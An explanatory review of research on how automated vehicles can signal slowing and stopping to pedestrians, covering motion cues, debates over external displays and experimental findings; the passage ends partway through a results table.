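# How automated vehicles should show pedestrians that they are slowing and have stopped

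## How a pedestrian judges whether a car is stopping

An automated vehicle drives itself, so a pedestrian has no human driver to look to for cues. Car makers and research groups have fitted such vehicles, or mock-ups of them, with lights, text panels, symbols and loudspeakers that address people outside. Researchers call these devices external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), or external interfaces for short. They are usually meant to help someone at the kerb, at a place without traffic lights, work out whether an approaching vehicle is going to stop. Researchers disagree about how much help that person needs, since pedestrians can already tell a good deal from how a braking car moves.

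### What there is to see from the kerb

Pedestrians judge whether a car is stopping mostly from its distance, its speed, when it begins to brake and how hard it brakes. Researchers also call these motion cues implicit communication, because the driver brakes in order to stop and informs onlookers only as a by-product. A hand wave or a flash of the headlights is explicit communication, because it serves only to inform and does not change the car's path.

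When asked how they judge whether a car is stopping, many people mention the driver. In the online study *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019), 66% of participants said they try to make eye contact at a crosswalk without lights, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so. Participants then looked at photographs of an approaching car, taken from adult eye height at six distances from 5 to 30 m and in nine kinds of light. In 91% of responses at 15 m and 60% at 5 m, they said they could not tell where the driver was looking. When they did claim to see the driver's gaze, they were right about 60% of the time, with only two answers to choose between. By the end, the share who believed pedestrians can see through windscreens well enough to make eye contact had dropped from 79% to 53%.

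AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that people decide based on the car's motion and afterwards attribute their decision to the driver's eyes. This explanation fits pedestrians who step out while the car is still far away better than the many who wait until it has almost stopped a few metres from them.

Observations on real streets support this. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, recorded 701 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens, nearly all on roads with a 50 km/h limit. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles sounded a horn or flashed their lights, and about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture. About half of the pedestrians interviewed in Leeds and Athens straight after crossing said they had used no information from the driver.

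An automated vehicle keeps every motion cue but loses the driver's hand gestures, facial expressions and eye contact, which Rouchitsas and Alm (2019) list in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*. This loss looks small on a 50 km/h street but is probably larger where the car's motion is ambiguous. The review *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) says that people first judge speed, distance and gap, then look to the driver for confirmation if they are in doubt, a step that a driverless car removes. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that drivers may signal more on slower roads, at short range, or when both parties have stopped and neither will go.

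### The vehicle's states, and some terms

For a pedestrian, a stop has four phases, or vehicle states: driving, slowing, stopped and about to move. Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, described an early interface that followed these phases closely. A strip of lights at the top of the windscreen gave four signals, meaning "I'm in automated mode", "I'm about to yield", "I'm waiting" and "I'm about to start driving". The researchers reasoned that people can see for themselves what a vehicle is doing now and mainly need help with what it will do next. Participants in the focus groups for *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study of displays for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, wanted to be shown the present state as well. They asked for a clear change of signal between slowing down and fully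 stopped.

Yielding means slowing or stopping to let someone else go first. A car can slow without yielding, so a pedestrian who correctly sees it slowing may still be wrong about the reason. At the Leeds junction in the street observations, 58% of vehicles slowed for other traffic and 30% for the pedestrian under observation.

A message to a pedestrian can be a state message, which describes what the vehicle is doing or will do, such as "SLOWING", or an instruction, which tells the pedestrian what to do, such as "WALK". Either can use one or more channels (light, text, symbols, speech or other sounds). Signal onset is when the interface switches on, measured from the start of braking.

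Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on a system matches its reliability. If a "SLOWING" sign is right on 95 of 100 approaches, a well-calibrated pedestrian uses it but still checks the car. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, such as stepping out because of the sign without checking that the car is braking. Pedestrians make the opposite error when they wait for a complete standstill from vehicles that always stop, which is safe but slow.

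People can also trust motion cues too much. In *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) placed 30 adults in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds and showed them short stretches of a driverless car's approach. When the car approached at a slow but constant 25 km/h from six seconds away, nearly 90% of first judgements were that it was stopping. From three seconds away, the figure was still about 65%.

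### One stop, second by second

A car travelling at 48 km/h (30 mph, or 13.4 m/s) and braking steadily at 2.24 m/s² takes 13.4 / 2.24 = 6.0 s to stop and covers 13.4² / (2 × 2.24) = 40 m. In this example, it stops 2.5 m short of the pedestrian, as the cars in the Leeds simulators do.

| Seconds after braking starts | Speed (km/h) | Metres left before it stops | Growth of the car's image (degrees per second) |
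|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 40 | 28 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 32 | 18 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 24 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car that brakes steadily to a stop over 40 m in 6 s covers the first 30 m in 3 s, when it is still moving at 6.7 m/s with 10 m left. If it brakes harder, at 2.99 m/s², it stops in 30 m and 4.5 s. The starting speed matters as much as the braking rate. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024), a field and virtual-reality comparison, had a car brake from 30 km/h at 0.9 m/s² for a "smooth" stop and 1.8 m/s² for an "aggressive" one, which works out at about 39 m in 9.3 s and 19 m in 4.6 s.

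The last column of the table describes the car's image in the pedestrian's eye. According to Tian and colleagues, a car of width *w* at distance *Z* fills a visual angle of 2 arctan(*w*/2*Z*). If it approaches at speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of *wv* / (*Z*² + *w*²/4). Researchers call this growth looming. The table assumes a car 1.8 m wide and a pedestrian straight ahead of it. Because the rate depends on the square of the distance, the shrinking distance outweighs the falling speed, and the image grows faster and faster until about a second before the car stops. A pedestrian judging by looming alone would therefore see a car that is braking properly as increasingly threatening for most of its stop.

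A pedestrian has to distinguish a braking car from one that is not braking, and early on the two look nearly identical. After one second, the braking car has travelled 1.1 m less than it would have at constant speed, and its image is 3.4 degrees wide instead of 3.5. After two seconds, the difference is 4.5 m, and the image is 5.1 degrees wide instead of 6.5.

A better cue in principle is the rate at which a quantity called tau changes. Tau is the car's visual angle divided by that angle's growth rate, and it is roughly the time until the car arrives if it keeps its present speed. At constant speed, tau drops by one second every second, a rate of −1. If the rate is −0.5 or higher, the car is braking hard enough to stop in time. In the worked stop, the rate jumps to about −0.47 when braking starts, is still only −0.37 three seconds later, and turns positive in the last second and a half. Participants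 in Tian's experiment answered "stopping" more often as this rate rose, but Tian and colleagues caution that researchers still dispute whether people use tau to detect collisions.

People can miss slight braking. In *A drift-diffusion model to explain vehicle deceleration detection of vulnerable road users* (2021), Trommler, Ackermann and Krems asked 62 people to watch videos of approaching cars and press a button once they had decided whether the car was braking. Any braking began when the video started. At 40 km/h, people detected strong braking (3.5 m/s²) far better than slight braking (1.5 m/s²), which they detected poorly. The researchers fitted a model in which a viewer gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. For slight braking at 40 km/h, the evidence on average favoured the wrong answer, that the car was not braking. Such braking is ordinary, and a car braking at 1.5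 m/s² from 40 km/h stops in about 41 m and 7.4 s, similar to the worked stop.

Gentle braking can still work well if it starts early enough. Tian and colleagues compared cars that braked from the start of the approach with cars that held their speed for a while and then braked harder. People recognised early braking more reliably, even where the visual evidence at the moment of judgement was about equal, and more of them set off before the car had stopped. This is probably because early braking gives people longer to accumulate evidence. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) similarly reports that, at the same speed, people begin to cross sooner when the car brakes earlier and stops farther from the crossing. Smoothness seems to matter as well. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested changes in braking as a way to convey how confident an automated vehicle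 was. Participants had trouble with the low-confidence version, probably because the irregular slowing misled them.

There is less evidence from real roads. Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, studied 137 people who crossed in front of the cars used to record a driving dataset in Singapore and Boston. Looming, and a measure that combined the car's direction with its closeness in time, had more influence on whether people sped up or slowed down than relative speed did. The model chose correctly between two options only 58% of the time, so this is weak evidence at most.

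An interface that lights up when the car starts braking has six seconds in the gentler stop, and four and a half in the harder one, before pedestrians can see that the car has stopped. They also need time to notice the signal. *Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022) reports a Leeds simulator experiment with 40 participants. The signals came on when the car was 38.5 m away, and participants pressed a button when they saw them, at about 31 m for flashing headlights and 28 m for a pulsing band of light. For a car that starts at 30 mph, that delay is between half a second and a second.

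### When people step out

Pedestrians mostly avoid crossing while a car is slowing. The clearest figures come from *Investigating Pedestrians' Crossing Behaviour During Car Deceleration Using Wireless Head Mounted Display* (Lee, Uttley and colleagues, 2019), in which 14 people aged 19 to 61 wore a headset and walked across a virtual road in a 13 by 9 m room at the University of Leeds. They started at the edge of a single lane 3.5 m wide. A white car and then a blue car approached from the right, one to eight seconds apart and both at 25, 30 or 35 mph, and participants were asked to cross between them if it felt safe. In half the trials the blue car kept its speed. In the other half it began to brake 32.5 m from the crossing path and stopped 2.5 m short of it. At 30 mph this meant braking at about 3 m/s² for 30 m, the harder of the two stops above. No car carried a display. Each person did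 144 trials in three blocks, which gave 1,008 trials with braking across all participants.

In 51% of those trials the pedestrian crossed before the car began braking, in 31% after it had stopped, and in only 18% while it was slowing. At higher speeds an even smaller share crossed while the car was slowing, although it braked harder and the slowing should have been easier to spot.

The sample was only 14 people, and the shares, including the 51%, depend on the gaps the researchers chose. At 30 mph, a car eight seconds behind another is 107 m back and drives for more than five seconds before it reaches the braking point. A car two seconds behind has already passed that point when the gap opens, so nobody could have crossed before it braked. The two-peaked pattern is more reliable than the percentages because it appeared again among the 40 participants in the 2022 study in trials without a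 display, and in Tian's experiment when the car started six seconds away.

Tian and colleagues explain the two peaks by a change of strategy. While the car is distant, people judge the size of the gap and pay little attention to braking. They crossed early no more often in front of braking cars than in front of cars that held their speed. Once the car is close, people watch what it does. In between, the cues conflict because the gap is shrinking while the speed is falling, and many people wait until one cue clearly favors crossing. Faster cars lead people to take more risk in the early decisions. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) notes that, for the same time to arrival, a faster car is farther away and looms less, so it seems safer to cross in front of.

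Pedestrians can learn to cross without waiting for a car to stop. Over the three blocks of the 2019 study, the share of crossings during braking rose and the share after the stop fell, while the share before braking stayed level. Participants had learned how these cars braked and no longer needed to see them stopped. In the 2022 study, people also set off sooner from block to block, even in trials with no signal. Experiments that test whether a display leads to earlier crossings therefore have to separate its effect from that of practice with the car.

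## Three views of what a slowing vehicle should tell pedestrians

If pedestrians can learn a car's braking habits during one experiment, the car may not need a display. Some researchers take this view, arguing that a vehicle that brakes early and clearly already gives pedestrians the information they need, and that a display mostly adds clutter. Others want a display that shows each stage of what the vehicle is doing and leaves pedestrians to decide whether to cross. A smaller number would turn the display on before anyone can see the braking, or use it to tell pedestrians outright that they can cross.

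Hardly anyone holds one of these positions without qualification. *Vulnerable road users and the coming wave of automated vehicles* (Tabone, de Winter and colleagues, 2021) is the best record of who thinks what. It summarises video interviews from May and June 2020 with 16 researchers in human factors (the study of how people use machines). The interviewees could correct their summaries, which are about 700 words each. The interviewers chose people with strong publication records and favoured the leaders of a European project on city automation, so the interviews are a good source of arguments but don't reliably show how common each view is. *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) collects three arguments against external interfaces and five in favour.

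### Braking as the message

Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019), in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car's motion as an external interface. After a field study in which pedestrians crossed in front of a seemingly driverless car with no display, they concluded that motion may be enough in routine encounters. Engineers still have to design that motion, and *The design of implicit pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions* (Moore, 2019), a Stanford doctoral thesis, sets out requirements for socially appropriate stopping and for the artificial engine sound of electric automated vehicles.

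De Winter and Dodou summarise the argument that displays aren't needed to replace the driver, because drivers seldom signal today and pedestrians can seldom see their eyes. Josef Krems and Claudia Ackermann of Chemnitz University of Technology told Tabone and colleagues that pedestrians usually decide whether to cross before they are close enough to see a driver's gestures, so a distant driverless car poses no new problem. They would avoid displays unless someone shows that the benefits are large.

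Motion also needs no translation. John D. Lee of the University of Wisconsin-Madison argued in his interview that people evolved to communicate through movement, and that a car can look menacing or safe depending on how it decelerates. Don Norman and Colleen Emmenegger of the University of California San Diego said people can tell from where a car stops at a crosswalk whether it will wait for them or is about to pull away.

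Displays might also do harm. Norman and Emmenegger expect messages on the outside of cars to distract people, especially where there are many vehicles, so that someone misses the signal that matters. Others worry about confusion. De Winter and Dodou list displays that people misunderstood, including the word "GO", arrows and a red lamp. In each case people could not be sure whether the display described the car or was an instruction to them. The most serious objection is that pedestrians may rely on displays too much. In one virtual-reality experiment, pedestrians had learned to trust a light strip, and many stepped out when it lit up on a car that did not stop.

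Another objection is that designers cannot agree on what to build. One survey had listed 70 concepts by mid-2019, and researchers disagree about colours, text and how a display should address one person in a crowd. De Winter and Dodou think it conceivable that nobody will ever resolve these problems and that the right answer is to have no display.

Relying on motion has drawbacks too, and the first is lost time. In the gentler of the two stops worked out earlier, the car takes about three quarters of a second longer to cover the same 40 m. That delay is small for one stop, but it would add up for an operator whose cars yield all day, unless pedestrians made up the time by crossing sooner.

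De Winter and Dodou argue for displays partly because people also misread motion. They cite an analysis of 56 European intersection crashes in which vehicles hit cyclists or pedestrians. In 36, the person hit had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for instance by assuming that the driver had seen them. These crashes support displays less than they seem to, because a vehicle that had failed to detect someone would not signal that it was yielding. Attempts to make motion more expressive provide a better argument. When researchers had a car drift sideways in its lane to show that it would stop, only a few viewers seemed to understand, and many suspected an error by the driver or the machine. Motion designed as a signal may need standards and training, just as a display does.

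Eye contact is the other weak spot. De Winter and Dodou accept that it makes no difference while the car is far away, but they cite evidence that it makes pedestrians more willing to cross when the car is slowing or waiting. Krems and Ackermann allow for a display when a pedestrian still does not know whether the car has detected them.

### Showing the vehicle's state and leaving the decision to the pedestrian

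The windscreen light strip with four signals, described earlier, is an early example of a display that changes with the vehicle's state. Azra Habibovic, who led that work, told Tabone and colleagues that a vehicle should communicate its intent and status without instructing anyone, because neighbouring vehicles might not stop as well. She also expected instructions to lead to legal trouble. Marieke Martens, Martin Baumann, Riender Happee and Jonas Bärgman, all researchers at European universities, also favoured showing status or intent over giving instructions.

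They argue that the computer has good information about the vehicle's speed, brakes and planned movements, but much poorer information about a motorcycle overtaking on the far side, or about which of three people at the kerb is reading the display. "SLOWING" is true for everybody who can see it, while "WALK" may be right for one of them and dangerous for another. Happee preferred status messages because a pedestrian may see a message meant for someone else and step out. John D. Lee expects people to rely too heavily on an instruction, whereas a statement of intent might prompt them to check the car and the rest of the road.

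Bärgman, discussing augmented-reality glasses, would reduce the message further. The glasses would only remove a warning symbol and never show a pedestrian that it is time to cross, like a traffic light with a red lamp but no green one.

None of these researchers wants the display to replace braking. Baumann would have the vehicle communicate mainly through its movement and add a simple signal where doubt remains. He thinks a display is essential when the vehicle and the pedestrian are each waiting for the other. Martens expects a display to help most at short range, because people watch the car's speed and distance when it is farther away. She would like the display to show that the vehicle will stop and where.

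They agree less about which facts count as the vehicle's state. De Winter and Dodou take over a list of four kinds of information:

- whether the vehicle is driving itself;
- what it is doing or about to do;
- what it has perceived;
- how it can cooperate with others.

The case for showing the driving mode comes from aviation, where investigators have traced many accidents to pilots who thought the automation was in a different mode. On the street, a mode light would help pedestrians understand why the person in the driver's seat is looking at a phone. Showing what the vehicle has perceived is more disputed. Pedestrians say they want to know that the vehicle has detected them, and Natasha Merat of the University of Leeds reported the same from her group's research. Martens would still withhold this information, because people could misunderstand it and end up in danger. For example, two people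 at the kerb might each think that an "I see you" message was meant for them.

Official guidance leans towards messages about the vehicle's state. According to Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) advise that a display, if a vehicle has one, should match the vehicle's motion, give no advice and use at most three messages. A vehicle with separate signals for driving, slowing, waiting and being about to move would exceed that limit.

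The most troublesome evidence against state messages comes from Krems and Ackermann, who are sceptical of displays altogether. They said that people in their studies wanted instructions, and found information about the vehicle's status ambiguous and less trustworthy. If that holds generally, few people may know how to use a state message, even though it is true for everyone. A display that reports slowing only once the car is visibly slowing also repeats what pedestrians can already see.

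### Announcing the stop early, or saying when to cross

Announcing a stop early and giving pedestrians an instruction are separate proposals, though both require pedestrians to rely more on the display. A vehicle could show "WILL STOP" well before it brakes and never give an instruction, or it could show "WALK" only after it has stopped.

De Winter and Dodou argue for early announcement under the name "superhuman performance". An automated vehicle's sensors collect data, and its computer classifies what is there and plans a path before the brakes act, so the plan to stop exists before the vehicle starts to slow. Human drivers have plans too, but theirs are vague and private, and they have no good way to show that they intend to keep or reduce speed. A display could show pedestrians the automated vehicle's plan.

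In the worked stop from 48 km/h, a pedestrian has almost no evidence that the car is slowing during the first second of braking. A signal that comes on one second before braking begins does so 13 m farther up the road, seven seconds before the car stops. De Winter and Dodou cite a virtual-reality experiment in which a display helped most when it changed before the car began to brake.

This argument holds even though today's drivers rarely signal to pedestrians, which is the strongest point for relying on motion alone. The display would add information that no pedestrian has ever had, rather than replace a driver's signals.

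An early signal is useful because it comes before anything in the car's motion confirms it, but this also makes it dangerous, since pedestrians cannot check it yet. John D. Lee hopes that a message will make people look for other cues, but that helps little when those cues are still 20 m away. The vehicle may also change its plan, or be stopping for someone farther down the road.

An instruction from a vehicle resembles a pedestrian traffic light, which people obey without considering what the cars are doing. De Winter and Dodou note that an instruction can be safe if the vehicle can establish that crossing is safe at that moment. They also report that people find "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" fairly unambiguous and process them quickly, while abstract lights take training or experience to understand. Among the people Tabone and colleagues interviewed, Shuchisnigdha Deb of the University of Texas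 at Arlington supported displays most strongly. She considers them essential on vehicles that need no driver, wants designers to borrow from existing pedestrian signals, and says text always works well if people can read it.

Deb accepts that a signal seen by several pedestrians at once may confuse them and even lead to accidents, but she considers it better than no signal. Norman and Emmenegger disagree. They call it very dangerous for a car to signal that others may proceed, and point out that drivers who wave people across sometimes cause accidents today. They say such a signal works only when so few people are around that it is obvious who it is meant for, and when no other vehicle can suddenly appear.

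An automated car differs from a traffic light here because it controls only itself, not every vehicle at the crossing. Cars could reduce this difference by sharing what they perceive, but de Winter and Dodou observe that someone would then have to decide whether a car or a remote computer has the authority to instruct people. They also note that most experiments have put one pedestrian in front of one automated vehicle. Instructions look most effective in that setting because there are no other cars and no other pedestrians to read them.

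### What 620 publications agree on

In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) reviewed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025 to find out whether the field is converging. They searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar on 9 July 2025 and found 1,961 unique records. They kept 512 after screening titles, abstracts and full texts, then added 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews. They included only peer-reviewed work in English, so the review omits theses and preprints and has thin coverage of practice in China.

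One author coded all the papers by hand, recording details such as the type of display, the message, the setting and the road users involved, and used document-analysis software only to catch omissions and mistakes. Another author checked a random tenth of the screening decisions. The coding largely reflects one person's judgment, although the team discussed doubtful cases.

Among the 563 papers mainly about external interfaces, 163 dealt with lights, 153 with screens or panels, 89 with message content and 88 with motion cues. Only 14 examined malfunctions, misleading signals and similar failures, and 12 examined timing. The case for early announcement, the boldest of the three positions, depends on evidence about failures and timing, so it has the fewest studies for or against it.

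Tran and colleagues compared the conclusions of the 55 reviews and taxonomies in their collection. The reviews broadly agree that pedestrians and automated vehicles need some form of interaction, and that messages should be easy to understand and convey the vehicle's state and intent without telling people what to do. Tran and colleagues also see research, industry and regulation converging on simple visual cues that clarify intent.

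Reviewers agree that vehicles should not give pedestrians instructions, but this agreement is weaker than it sounds. Tran and colleagues note that pedestrians in experiments sometimes prefer direct instructions. Tran and colleagues also rely partly on a review by Rouchitsas and Alm, who advise against instructions because several pedestrians may need different advice at the same moment. That is a sound argument about crowded streets, but it comes from the review's introduction, which sketches the ideal interface, and not from the experiments reviewed.

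The reviews also do not agree on whether a vehicle needs a display in addition to its motion. The phrase "some form of interaction" includes braking, so even someone who wants no displays can accept it. Lee and Domeyer review a decade of research and also conclude that the need remains unclear, which they attribute to a lack of clear measures for judging displays.

The choice of channel is equally unsettled. Bad weather and bright light make visual displays harder to see, and background noise drowns out sound signals. Vibration requires pedestrians to carry a device. People have to learn what an abstract light means, and differences in language and culture can make text and icons hard to understand. Most studies tested a single channel, and the few that compared several had small samples.

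Tran and colleagues considered a meta-analysis, which would have combined many experiments into one estimate of how much displays help, but decided against it. Studies gave the same name to measures that they had defined differently. In one experiment, for example, being ready to cross means holding down a button, and in another it means walking across a room, so an average of the two would describe neither. The studies' settings also ranged from virtual reality to real roads, and many studies left out effect sizes or reported only qualitative findings. As a result, nobody has a single figure for the benefit of a display, and anyone judging between the three positions has to compare experiments one at a time.

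### When, for whom and in which form

Tran and colleagues propose asking when a display is needed, for whom, and which kind, rather than whether displays are necessary in general. They expect displays to matter most where the situation is ambiguous or complex, or where people and vehicles share space, and least where clear rules and signals apply. They also expect the need to shrink as people get used to automated vehicles, which fits what Bärgman and Habibovic said in their interviews. Children, older adults and people with disabilities may benefit more than experienced pedestrians, who may rely mainly on the vehicle's motion.

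They find a precedent in the audible and vibrating signals that help blind people at pedestrian crossings. In the United States, major organisations representing blind people disagreed about whether such signals were needed, and critics raised the same worries about poor design and overreliance that they now raise about displays on cars. The debate progressed when people began to ask which crossings and users needed the signals, and whether to use a tone, a vibration or speech.

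Under the proposed standards, every vehicle would carry a basic interface that uses simple forms and culturally neutral colours and conveys only what is needed to prevent confusion. Manufacturers could add to it for particular places or groups of people. Regulators already treat turn signals this way, fixing the colour and blinking rate and leaving the styling to the manufacturer.

This is a sensible way to organise the question, but someone who favours motion alone could accept all of it and still say that displays are hardly ever needed. Its expectations about where displays will help also come largely from reasoning, because researchers have seldom studied those situations. In the collection that Tran and colleagues coded, 12 papers dealt with ambiguous or hazardous traffic situations, 13 with poor visibility and 11 with differences in mobility, senses or cognition. Under the layered design,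 pedestrians who have learned to expect a detailed signal in one district may also take its absence in the next to mean that the car will not stop, unless the basic layer is the same everywhere and people know to rely on it.

### Where the evidence could change minds

If pedestrians cross just as early and safely in front of a car that brakes early and steadily, whether or not it has a display, there is a strong case for relying on motion alone and keeping displays for special situations. If a display does help, it may do so simply by lighting up. A display that changes with each stage of the stop is worth the extra messages only if pedestrians use the information in those changes.

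Whether a vehicle should announce a stop before it brakes depends on how much sooner people cross, how often the announcement is wrong, and whether people who have come to trust it still look at the car. The choice between "SLOWING" and "WALK" depends on whether people misread messages about what the vehicle is doing often enough to outweigh the risk that an instruction reaches the wrong person, or reaches the right person just as another car arrives. Even if lights, text and sound each work alone, a vehicle that uses several of them has to synchronize them with one another and with its brakes. Supporters of using motion alone would count every mismatch as a reason to leave the display off.

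## Whether a display adds anything to the braking itself

A display adds something to braking if people act differently when two cars brake in the same way and only one shows a signal. Researchers have made that comparison with videos, in a walk-in simulator, on test tracks and at a real crosswalk. Some found no difference. In the most favourable case, people set off two and a half seconds sooner when the car showed a signal.

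The answer also depends on what researchers measure. With a display, people may say they feel safer or more willing to cross but step out no sooner, or they may step out sooner without feeling safer.

### Lights that people understand

*Pedestrians' perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs* (Horn, Madigan and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest null result, from a test with a real automated car. In the study, 24 employees of a car maker's research centre stood beside a test track in Orbassano, Italy, while a Jeep drove itself towards them at up to 13 km/h with a safety driver on board. A strip of cyan lights at the bottom of the windscreen stayed dark, pulsed slowly along its whole length, or lit up in a short block that followed the pedestrian. Participants looked away until the car was roughly 10, 15 or 20 m away, then stepped forward, turned to face it and raised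 an arm as soon as they felt safe to cross. In other trials they raised an arm when they noticed the car braking or when they first saw the light.

The light made no reliable difference to when people noticed the braking or felt safe to cross. At 20 m, most people raised an arm before the car began to brake. Ratings of safety and confidence averaged about 9 out of 10 with and without the light, so a display could hardly have improved them. Missing video and positioning data left only 17 to 21 people in each comparison, too few to rule out a small effect.

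The car was also so slow that participants could tell most of what it was doing from its movement, and Horn and colleagues think a difference might appear at higher speeds. Nobody had told the participants what the lights meant. When asked about the pulsing strip afterwards, 13 thought it meant that the car had detected them, five that it was braking and four that it was safe to cross.

The Leeds simulator experiment of 2022 had a different result with higher speeds and a familiar signal. Lee and colleagues had people cross between two cars at the same three speeds as in the 2019 headset study, with gaps of two to five seconds. The second car showed a signal in half of the trials in which it braked, so each person saw the same braking with and without one. Twenty people saw flashing headlights and twenty saw a slowly pulsing band of cyan light. The researchers did not explain either signal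 to the participants.

People set off 1.1 s sooner on average with flashing headlights and 0.2 s sooner with the light band, which had no effect until after at least one block of trials. They noticed the headlights from about 3 m farther away than the band, which is too little to explain the difference. Lee and colleagues attribute much of it to familiarity, because British drivers often flash their headlights to let others go first, although the Highway Code tells them to flash only to make others aware of their presence.

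The gain from flashing the headlights depended heavily on the gap between the cars. At 25 mph with a two-second gap, people in the first block set off 3.8 s after the first car had passed if the second car only braked, and 1.3 s after if it also flashed its headlights. With a five-second gap the figures were 1.7 s and 1.4 s, and the headlights made no reliable difference at any speed. A car five seconds back is still more than 50 m away when the gap opens, and the headlights did not flash until it was 38.5 m away, so many people had already left the kerb. The headlights also made less difference from block to block, probably because people had gained practice with the cars' braking.

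People who set off sooner did not feel safer. Their safety ratings averaged 3.38 out of 4 with the headlights and 3.36 without. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (2024), a headset experiment with 30 people, found a drawback to a familiar signal, which led to more crossings whether or not the car was yielding.

Researchers can make a new light familiar by explaining it first. In *From Visions to Reality*, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) showed 43 participants each light and held practice runs before testing them on a track in Braunschweig. They told participants that the test van drove itself, though it had a hidden driver. The van approached at 30 km/h from the right, so participants did not have priority, and braked at either 1.73 m/s² from 27.5 m away or 2.77 m/s² from 20 m. Participants set off 1.5 s after braking began when a light band pulsed to show that the van would yield, compared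 with 2.5 s when the band was dark.

A steady light showed only that the van was automated. People rated the van's behaviour as less safe with this light than with no light (4.4 against 4.9 out of 7). Lau and colleagues suggest that participants were waiting for the light to pulse, but it never did.

On a street, the light would probably save less than the full second, because the researchers had just taught people which light meant the van would yield and had asked them to cross as soon as they recognised that it would. The earlier experiments that Lau and colleagues review had mixed results. Loew and colleagues (2022) found that people crossed earlier in front of a real car with a light. Faas and colleagues (2020) found that people felt safer but did not reliably set off sooner. In a BMW simulator study, people set off sooner once researchers had explained the signals.

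### Gentle stops and abrupt stops

In the Braunschweig experiment, the pulsing light saved about as much time when the car braked earlier and more gently (1.1 s) as when it braked later and harder (0.9 s). At a real crosswalk, however, the light changed behaviour only when the car braked gently.

Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 32 people, aged 40 on average, on a university campus in Alcalá de Henares, Spain. A self-driving car travelled at 30 km/h with a backup driver in the front seat. It braked either gently, at 0.86 m/s² from 40 m, or abruptly, at 1.73 m/s² from 20 m. In half the runs, a strip of lights in the front bumper was red while the car cruised and turned green when it began to brake. Participants stood with their backs to the road, turned round on a cue and crossed when they chose. The researchers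 recorded how far away the car was when each person entered its lane.

When the car braked gently, people entered its lane while it was farther away if the light strip was green rather than dark. When it braked abruptly, the light made no reliable difference. Yet in the questionnaires, people said the light made them more confident that the car would yield, however it braked. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend more on the risk they perceive in the car's movement than on the display. Timing probably matters too, because the abrupt stop lasts half as long as the gentle one and gives people half as long to respond to the green light.

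The abrupt stop in Alcalá used the same braking rate as the softer of the Braunschweig stops, where the light did lead participants to cross earlier. The braking rate alone therefore cannot explain why the Alcalá study found no effect. The Braunschweig participants knew that a pulse meant the van would yield, and their task was to act on it. In Alcalá, the researchers had said only that green meant the car had detected something in its path and was "acting accordingly". Participants there also stood at a marked crosswalk, where they could expect a car to stop anyway.

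In *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians* (2021), Dey, Matviienko and colleagues studied much harder braking. Participants on a test track moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross as a car approached. According to Lau and colleagues, the car braked at 2.4 m/s² from 45 m in the gentle stop and at 5.2 m/s² from 24 m in the aggressive one. Lee and colleagues report that a display made people more willing to cross in the gentle stop, but made no difference in the aggressive one or when the car kept its speed. When the display and the movement contradicted each other, people relied on the movement.

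Videos of hard braking gave the opposite result. In *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, Tian, Luo and Tan (2025) showed 23 people in their twenties films of a car travelling at 50 km/h when 50 m away and stopping where the viewer stood. The car braked mildly, sharply, or mildly at first and then harder. In half of the six films, a screen above the grille displayed "Please Cross" in green Chinese characters. Viewers swiped up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross rose or fell.

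The text made viewers more willing to cross, starting three seconds before the stop with mild braking and the mixed pattern, and two seconds before with sharp braking. In all three cases the effect lasted until at least a second after the stop. Viewers also reported feeling less anxious and perceiving less risk. Without the text, they needed time even after a sharp stop to be sure the car would stay put.

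The text made the clearest difference with the mixed pattern. In interviews, viewers said the early slowing looked like yielding but the car then kept going fast enough to make them doubt it.

The paper's table comparing text with no text has the column headings of a different comparison, so the timings above rely on the paper's remark that the effect came later with sharp braking. The F and p values for the overall analysis also do not match, which weakens the claim that the text's benefit depended on how the car braked. The second-by-second differences between text and no text are still large enough to be convincing. A bigger limitation is that the text was an instruction. A viewer who swipes up on reading "Please Cross" may simply be complying, and faces no risk in front of a screen.

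### How much weight the braking carries

One experiment can be used to compare how braking and a light display affect the decision to cross. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 students with films of a car that had animated white lights across its grille. The car either kept a speed of 30 km/h or braked to a stop, with a time gap of 2.5 or 5 seconds. The lights flashed or swept outwards, over a small or large area, in loops of 0.25 or 0.5 seconds. Students pressed a key if they would cross.

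| Share of trials in which students chose to cross | Car kept its speed | Car braked to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fast animation (0.25 s loop) | 287 of 640 (45%) | 547 of 640 (85%) |
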